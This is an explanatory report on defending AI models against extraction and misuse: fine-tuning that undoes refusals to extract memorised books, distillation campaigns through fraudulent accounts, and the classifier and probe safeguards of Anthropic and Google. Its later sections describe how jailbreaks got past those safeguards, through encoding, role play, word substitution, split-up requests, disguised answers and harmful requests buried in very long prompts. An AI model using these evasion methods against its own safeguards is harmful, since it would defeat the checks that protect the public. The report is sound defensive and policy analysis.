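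Fine-tuning can undo the effect of refusal training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the full text of books, then tested them on books outside the fine-tuning data. The study covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. After training only on Murakami's books, the models could reproduce work by more than 30 unrelated authors, in some cases over 80% of a book, with single passages longer than 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain those books, so the weights must already have held the text. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models therefore can't rely on refusals to prevent extraction of memorised text.

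Nasr and colleagues write that further training can make a model forget memorised text, but that this may take several passes over the new data, and that fine-tuning is usually far shorter than the original training. They think this is why chat training had left so much of it in place.

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses the cause more directly, but it can only help future models, and the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, an open model, trained with and without duplicates. Removing them reduced the estimated number of memorised passages from 4.37 million to 4.15 million in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and made almost no difference in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The memorised share of output rose slightly in both. The researchers attribute this to the coarse method of finding duplicates. If a developer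 removes only duplicate documents, for instance, a famous paragraph can survive in thousands of different pages that quote it.

Once a provider retires a model, customers can no longer use it to extract the text it memorised. This works only if the provider withdraws the model everywhere, and customers who depend on an old snapshot will want to keep it. The provider may also have trained the successor on the same books. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the models that replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduce less memorised text.

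### A rare bug or a stored copy

OpenAI responded to a lawsuit from the *New York Times* in January 2024 by calling regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero" (Fortune, 2024). It added that the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts and picked the best examples from many attempts.

The 2023 measurements support the word "rare", at least for chat models that nobody is trying to exploit. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chat model a simpler prompt without the repetition, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a passage that matched their index. The word "bug" is harder to defend, because every model they studied, including models from several other developers, had memorised some of its training data. Memorisation therefore looks like a normal result of training on text at this scale.

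In the book experiments, the researchers were also deliberately trying to extract text, and they used books they had reason to expect would work. They chose mostly titles that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) had found Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised heavily. They extracted nothing from *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, with any of the four products. The study tested only fourteen books, including the one published too late for training, so it can't show how much of an average book a model would recite. Neither the study nor *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested any model released in 2026.

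The attack makes little sense as a method of piracy, since anyone who wants to read Harry Potter can buy it for far less than $120. The financial risk to providers comes from copyright claims, and the difference between an exploit and a vulnerability could matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues point to litigation over whether a model is a copy of the text it has memorised, including a German case that GEMA, a music-rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, and the company said the next month that it was appealing. If courts decide that the weights are a copy, a provider could be liable even if its filters stopped the model from ever reproducing the text.

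## Large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts

To copy a model's abilities, rather than its weights or the books it memorised, a rival needs only many ordinary answers. It trains its own model (the student) on them to imitate the first (the teacher). On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer.

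Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the three labs therefore used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

### What the companies reported

Anthropic attributed part of the traffic to each of the three labs and explained why. Much of the evidence was metadata, the technical details that accompany a request.

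| Company | Exchanges | What it targeted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
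| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The labs used the answers in several ways. A student model can simply learn to imitate them. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a rubric, so Claude served as the reward model for DeepSeek's training. In other prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer already given. The steps can teach a student model a method, so it learns much more than it would from the answer alone.

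Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes both. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, and that Chinese companies reached its models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. According to Just Security, the memo also said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

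The counts grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation among other kinds of misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for at least seven Chinese labs, including 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

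Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. Some of those requests contained sensitive personal data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. So people who thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi, were sending private material to an American company.

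### What outsiders have checked

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Anthropic's February post includes only one example of the traffic, a prompt that approximates the ones it saw, so readers cannot verify the counts or the attribution from the post. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and used the post to argue that distillation is a reason to keep them.

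Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits architectural changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This denial does not settle whether Moonshot used Claude. In CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the Chinese embassy in Washington calls the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and the foreign ministry calls the accusations unfounded. Neither the embassy nor the ministry mentions the accounts in the quoted remarks.

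On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies date the activity from late 2024 and claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

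The advisory is weak confirmation because some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. For Moonshot, the advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and Infobae describes a failed attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable. If Zhipu's attempt was that one case, the agencies and Anthropic disagree about Moonshot. These errors and gaps suggest that nobody checked the lists of models carefully, though they don't clear anyone.

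The best independent evidence concerns one technique for recovering the reasoning that providers hide. Providers now hide most of their models' reasoning because it makes good training data. Some APIs send the hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that the provider needn't store it. In early July 2026, security researchers testing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found that they could get a weaker model from the same company to write out the contents of a stronger model's block. After reporting this to the providers, they could no longer do it.

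OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the same hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. The operators did not break the encryption. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern, and stopped the campaign by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI put people associated with Moonshot at the core but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group. OpenAI gave no success rate. The researchers confirmed that the weakness was real, but this doesn't establish who used it or how much they got.

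### Why a limit on each account fails

Providers already cap the number of requests an account may send. Dividing each reported campaign by its accounts shows how little this does:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 |
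| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Requests for OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

The averages are rough, and the two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods but disagree, perhaps because Anthropic defined the campaign differently. Still, Moonshot's accounts each averaged fewer than six forwarded requests a day, and even the busiest accounts in the table, Alibaba's, averaged about 470 exchanges a day over three months. A limit of 500 a day would not have blocked Alibaba's accounts on an average day, but an honest company with a few thousand pupils on its homework app would reach it by midday. If the provider lowers the limit, the distiller opens more accounts, and the honest company has to ask for an exemption.

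To see a campaign, the provider has to find the accounts that belong together and judge them as one customer. Anthropic has not published its procedure, but the signals it describes fit together roughly like this:

1. For every account, the provider records traits that are expensive to vary, such as the payment method, the network address, the software that sends the requests and the hours of activity.
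2. It links any two accounts that share several of these traits.
3. It gathers linked accounts into clusters and adds up each cluster's traffic.
4. It compares the prompts within a cluster, looking for a common template and a narrow range of topics.
5. It acts on the whole cluster and watches for replacements with the same traits.

Providers need to compare accounts on several traits because unrelated accounts often match by coincidence. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts matched on every chosen trait only once in 10 million pairs, the provider would still see 50,000 false links. But most of these would join only two accounts, and a cluster of several hundred would almost never form by chance.

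Accounts can easily look linked for innocent reasons. A company's employees share a network, a credit card and office hours, and a university class may send the same assignment on the same evening, so the timing and content of requests matter. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, which it interpreted as load balancing, in which a central system spreads work over many accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies' warning signs include use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

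In Anthropic's sample prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer could send that prompt, but there are few innocent explanations for hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill. The Alibaba campaign was even easier to identify. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that over 3,500 accounts used a single fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, which let Anthropic tie all 151 million exchanges to one operation.

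A distiller can learn from such mistakes. Proxy services already mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded real users' questions, which also weakens the fourth step because those questions follow no template and vary as much as any other user's. The provider then has to rely more on evidence from the accounts and the infrastructure behind them.

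A provider can find a cluster of accounts and close them without knowing who runs them. To name a company, it needs further evidence, such as metadata that matches an employee or information from another provider that saw the same actors. A proxy makes identification harder because one pool of accounts may serve several buyers.

### What the defences cost honest customers

Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often, so the extra checks fall on students, researchers and young companies. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recommend light identity checks for API customers, particularly high-volume ones. Focusing on high-volume customers would spare most people, but it would miss accounts that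 send only six requests a day.

Some checks intrude on people who have done nothing unusual. In March 2026 Anthropic quietly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, proxies and domains linked to Chinese AI companies, and it stopped after a researcher discovered the checks, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. Such a test could flag a traveller whose laptop is set to Beijing time. Xataka also reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Not all of those blocks were for distillation, but if 1% of them were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly blocked 114,000 accounts.

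Providers can block resellers to try to reduce the supply of accounts. Wildeford and Bearman want providers to sue these proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations", because the proxies profit from every request and face little legal risk. But some gateways that carry many companies' models are legitimate businesses that developers use to compare models or pay a single bill. A provider that cuts off an entire gateway to stop one distiller also loses those customers, so it would do better to have the gateway close the accounts involved. OpenAI worked with third-party providers this way in July.

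Hiding the reasoning has the strongest published results, though they come from OpenAI's internal tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a later OpenAI report, in which attacks that tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had begun scanning what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. It had also tied each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so that if anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed.

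OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with the exact reasoning and some with summaries of it. The models trained on the exact reasoning did better, so showing only summaries gives some protection against distillation. The answers are still useful to a distiller, though, and a lab can ask a model to explain an answer afterwards, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

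Hiding the reasoning also hurts customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise agents, since the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar restriction at Anthropic, called preserved thinking, which stops users from modifying the conversation history. Developers who trim old messages to save money may have to rebuild their applications to comply.

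A provider can alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher model chooses each token, so that its written reasoning harms a student model trained on it. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, students learned significantly less from this text than from the teacher's ordinary output, even when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. The result is promising but narrow, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, while a customer who asks for a legal memo or a program design may care about the reasoning itself.

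The US agencies go further and suggest that providers vary the reasoning or style of answers to suspected distillers, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. For confirmed distillers, they would allow providers to change the responses themselves. The danger is false positives, because distillers are rare among customers. As with flags on single requests, even an accurate detector could pick out more honest accounts than guilty ones, and the honest customers would get worse service without knowing why.

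An honest customer can complain about an error message but probably won't notice a slightly worse answer. The agencies warn that distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so secret degradation may last longest for honest customers. A provider could reduce this harm by degrading answers only for confirmed clusters and blocking doubtful ones.

Watermarks can provide evidence of distillation afterwards, though they don't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to make its model slightly favour certain tokens where several would do. A student model trained on enough of this text acquires the same preference, which the provider can then test for. The change in wording has little effect on customers. However, methods based on token statistics often raise false alarms, and because chatbot text is now all over the web, a developer's model might pick up a watermark without the developer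 opening an account. The evidence Anthropic listed in February doesn't include a watermark.

Sharing indicators between companies helps most against networks that spread their requests over several providers. Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors and confirmed some of its attributions. OpenAI passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels. The drawbacks for customers are that other companies may repeat one company's mistake about them, and that competitors exchange information about who uses their products. Companies also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes guidance or legislation that would clearly permit such sharing.

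How well these measures work is hard to judge. The February disclosure attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Later counts were 23 million over three months of summer for Moonshot and 12.1 million over two weeks for DeepSeek. Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, but closing accounts did not end it. According to Infobae, Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable because the model's defences were harder to get past, then turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. The newer safeguards therefore had some success, but a provider has to protect every model it still sells.

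In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who saw the crackdown as a threat to Chinese developers. By then, Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule. But the United States tightened access to overseas computing in the same month, so the delay isn't evidence of what the safeguards achieved by themselves.

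### How much a student learns

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale of the campaigns, which is a poor measure of what a student model learned. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller collects and partly on how much computing power it has for training.

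If an average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would contain 16 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would contain about 150 billion. Pretraining, the stage that builds a large model's basic abilities, uses many trillions of tokens, so the answers could not replace it. But they could supply a great deal of material for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine how a model reasons, writes code or uses tools.

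Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the same distinction, telling VOA that measures against distillation will probably affect some Chinese labs sooner because they hit the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power matter more for the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. A Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents is consistent with his view. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the review found distillation in mainstream industrial use and describes it as a technique that can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

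Sokhansanj argued in July that the companies' own numbers cast doubt on the threat, because DeepSeek had sent Claude far fewer prompts than Moonshot or MiniMax yet made some of China's most powerful models. This was a reasonable inference from the February figures, but the September count for DeepSeek makes it much weaker. Sokhansanj also left out whatever DeepSeek collected from other providers. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions, concede that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed, because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training data and don't always improve the result.

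The direct test would be to train the same model once with the distilled data and once without, which only the accused labs could do. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question, including whether distillation removes a model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep these safeguards, but its February post reports no test of this.

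### Whether distillation is theft

Google called the campaigns against Gemini a form of intellectual property theft. Sokhansanj argues that existing law doesn't support this claim. Copyright protects a company's code, which distillation doesn't copy, and US law doesn't grant copyright in text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship. Patent law doesn't cover distillation either, because training on a model's answers doesn't in itself use a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but a provider shows its model's answers to anyone with an account.

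He allowed that the argument would change if distillers could obtain full, unpublished reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they could. Since then, Anthropic has reported that Moonshot recovered complete reasoning traces from Claude, and independent researchers have shown that such recovery was possible. Providers encrypt these traces to keep them secret, so a trade secret claim over hidden reasoning looks much stronger than one over ordinary answers, although it would still need proof of who took what.

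Sokhansanj prefers to target the false accounts, and thinks using them might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough for an offence under that act, but opening new accounts under false identities after the provider has cut off the old ones might be. This approach also avoids giving AI companies a new property right in everything their models write.

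Many critics consider the complaint hypocritical coming from these companies. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese labs' conduct differed from their own, and got no reply. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three, testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials likewise called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

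The double standard weakens the providers' moral claim more than their practical one. A provider may refuse to serve customers who lie about who they are, however it obtained its own training data. Fraud is the providers' strongest ground, and they can act on it without calling distillation theft.

### What the US government has done

In April 2026 the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation that warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. But Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, called legitimate distillation vital to open models. The White House has also suggested that the government and the labs share information more closely. Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions.

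Wildeford and Bearman had asked for two stronger measures. One was to put the accused companies on the Entity List, so that exporting controlled American technology to them would require a licence, which is normally refused. The other was to impose sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft, though they admitted that applying it to distillation would be a novel reading. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that both sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" where distillation became intellectual property theft. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any company on the list over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy.

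The September advisory recommends that providers detect the campaigns, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share what they learn. The Commerce Department has taken firmer action with a rule on chips. Since 19 November, the rule has covered some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Operators that already do so may need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

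## Classifiers that Anthropic and Google run around their models

Providers catch distillers mainly by looking at who sends requests and how many they send. A jailbreak can come from a single account that otherwise behaves normally, so providers also have to check the content of the question and the answer. Anthropic and Google use classifiers for this, and both have published details of the classifiers' design, overhead and failures.

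### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in plain language. The chemistry list, for example, permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. Anthropic turns the list into a pair of classifiers in five steps:

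1. A language model without refusal training writes questions that fall under each rule, then harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and recasts some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary questions collected from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.
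5. It fine-tunes one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks.

The output classifier has the harder task because customers expect to read an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. The reader has already seen the dangerous part if the classifier stops the answer too late, but a false alarm cuts off a good answer.

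### Two months of private testing and a week in public

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get all ten answered. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which Anthropic rounds down to "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports. No report showed all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine showed more than six answered.

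The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unsellable but should have made it hard to get past. The best entries mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out answers so long that they covered enough points on the grading rubric. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker less than their scores suggest.

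The team measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the programme. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is low because many participants had watered down their questions.

Anthropic then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content, and limited it to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

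From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with these safeguards, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. The successful methods included encoding text, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

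Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. Both points are fair, but investigating and retraining help only if the provider notices the pattern in time.

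Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected on the first day that the contest recognised only a single universal jailbreak, since a technique that got answers to some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who complained that Anthropic was getting volunteers to do its work "with no reward". The company announced prizes on the third day. It later began to count any attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability, which partly meets Willison's objection.

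### Why Anthropic redesigned the system

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that the first design handled badly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces spread through a longer text, and the model puts them together. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. The input and output classifiers worked separately, so neither could assess the question and answer together.

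These tricks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They warned that the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy less. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* confirmed this with jailbreaks that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers and reduced the model's ability very little.

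The redesign, Constitutional Classifiers++, took three steps. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. This raised the classifiers' compute cost by half. To bring the cost down, the team then put a cheaper classifier in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the expensive one. Finally, it replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which scores the model's internal activity. The results for each stage were:

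| System | Compute, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

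Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison is misleading because the first number is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the second is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month. Anthropic's rebuild of the old design refused 0.073% of live traffic. Refusals fell by about a third from that rate, and both intermediate designs refused less than the new system. The reduction in compute is much larger and better supported.

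### What two-stage screening costs

When a system has only one classifier, every false alarm means a refusal. In a two-stage design, a false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second, so the provider can make the first stage much more sensitive. The average cost per request is

*average cost = c₁ + s × c₂*

where *c₁* is the cost of the first stage, *c₂* the cost of the second and *s* the share of traffic passed on.

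Suppose the second stage costs 100 units per request and the first costs a third of that. If the first stage passes on 5% of requests, the average cost is 33 + 0.05 × 100 = 38 units, which is 62% less than sending everything to the second stage. Passing on 10% would add only 5 units. The first stage accounts for most of the cost because it checks every request. In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the first stage also cost a third as much as the second. It passed on about 10% of requests and accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

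Providers can therefore save more computation by making the first stage lighter. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, this weighted sum is the only extra work. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two approaches for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

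If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5% of traffic, the average is about 5 units instead of 38. In practice, Anthropic's probe passed on 5.5%, which gives an average of about 5.5 units. The earlier cascade's 43 units is 7.8 times as much, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that retrieving the activations caused no detectable delay on a small open model that handled one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it handled eight together.

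The formula leaves out attacks that the first stage misses, which never reach the second stage. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the whole system catches 93%, and improving the second stage cannot raise that above 98%. Anthropic set the first threshold in its two-classifier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own tests.

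The labels Anthropic used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. A probe that learned to score every token in such an exchange as harmful would raise alarms at ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrated the training on the passages that the probe scored as most harmful, which left it free to score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger the probe. When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score combines the probe's result (55%) with the classifier's (45%). The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. The probe alone raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

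### How much the red-team result proves

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that met Anthropic's strict threshold.

This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is a very small count. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a design no better than the old one would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts are not independent, since a skilled tester who finds a weak spot keeps working on it, so the comparison is even weaker.

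Bounty programmes can miss universal jailbreaks because they only test what participants can do in the time they are willing to spend. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, and Cunningham and colleagues cited this as evidence of protection in an abstract for the ICLR conference. But according to a footnote in the full paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

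A bug in the software around the classifiers can serve as a jailbreak. During the first bounty programme, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic fixed the error and now recommends testing the complete system.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because penetration testers ask much the same questions as attackers. The Gemini probes read only the prompt, from one layer in the middle of the model, while Anthropic's read every layer and also monitor the answer.

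The early versions worked on short prompts and failed on long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker can put a harmful request anywhere in the prompt. The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score +20 each and every other token scores −1, a 500-token prompt averages +1.1, and a threshold of zero catches the attack. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 50 harmful tokens averages about −1, so the attack gets through.

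Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another. If one harmless token in a million gets a freakishly high score, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The test results show both failures:

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
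| Average weighted towards important tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The fourth design, which the researchers chose for further experiments, slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average of the scores at each position and takes the highest. Averaging dilutes a single unusually high score, while a harmful passage still stands out however long the rest of the prompt is. Training the older design directly on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory.

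Google's two-stage system, in which the probe passed 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. By the formula above, it costs about 8% as much as sending every prompt to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the ranking by error rate may not hold, but that would not change the saving.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Flash, which costs over 10,000 times as much to run, missed 21%. The probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts.

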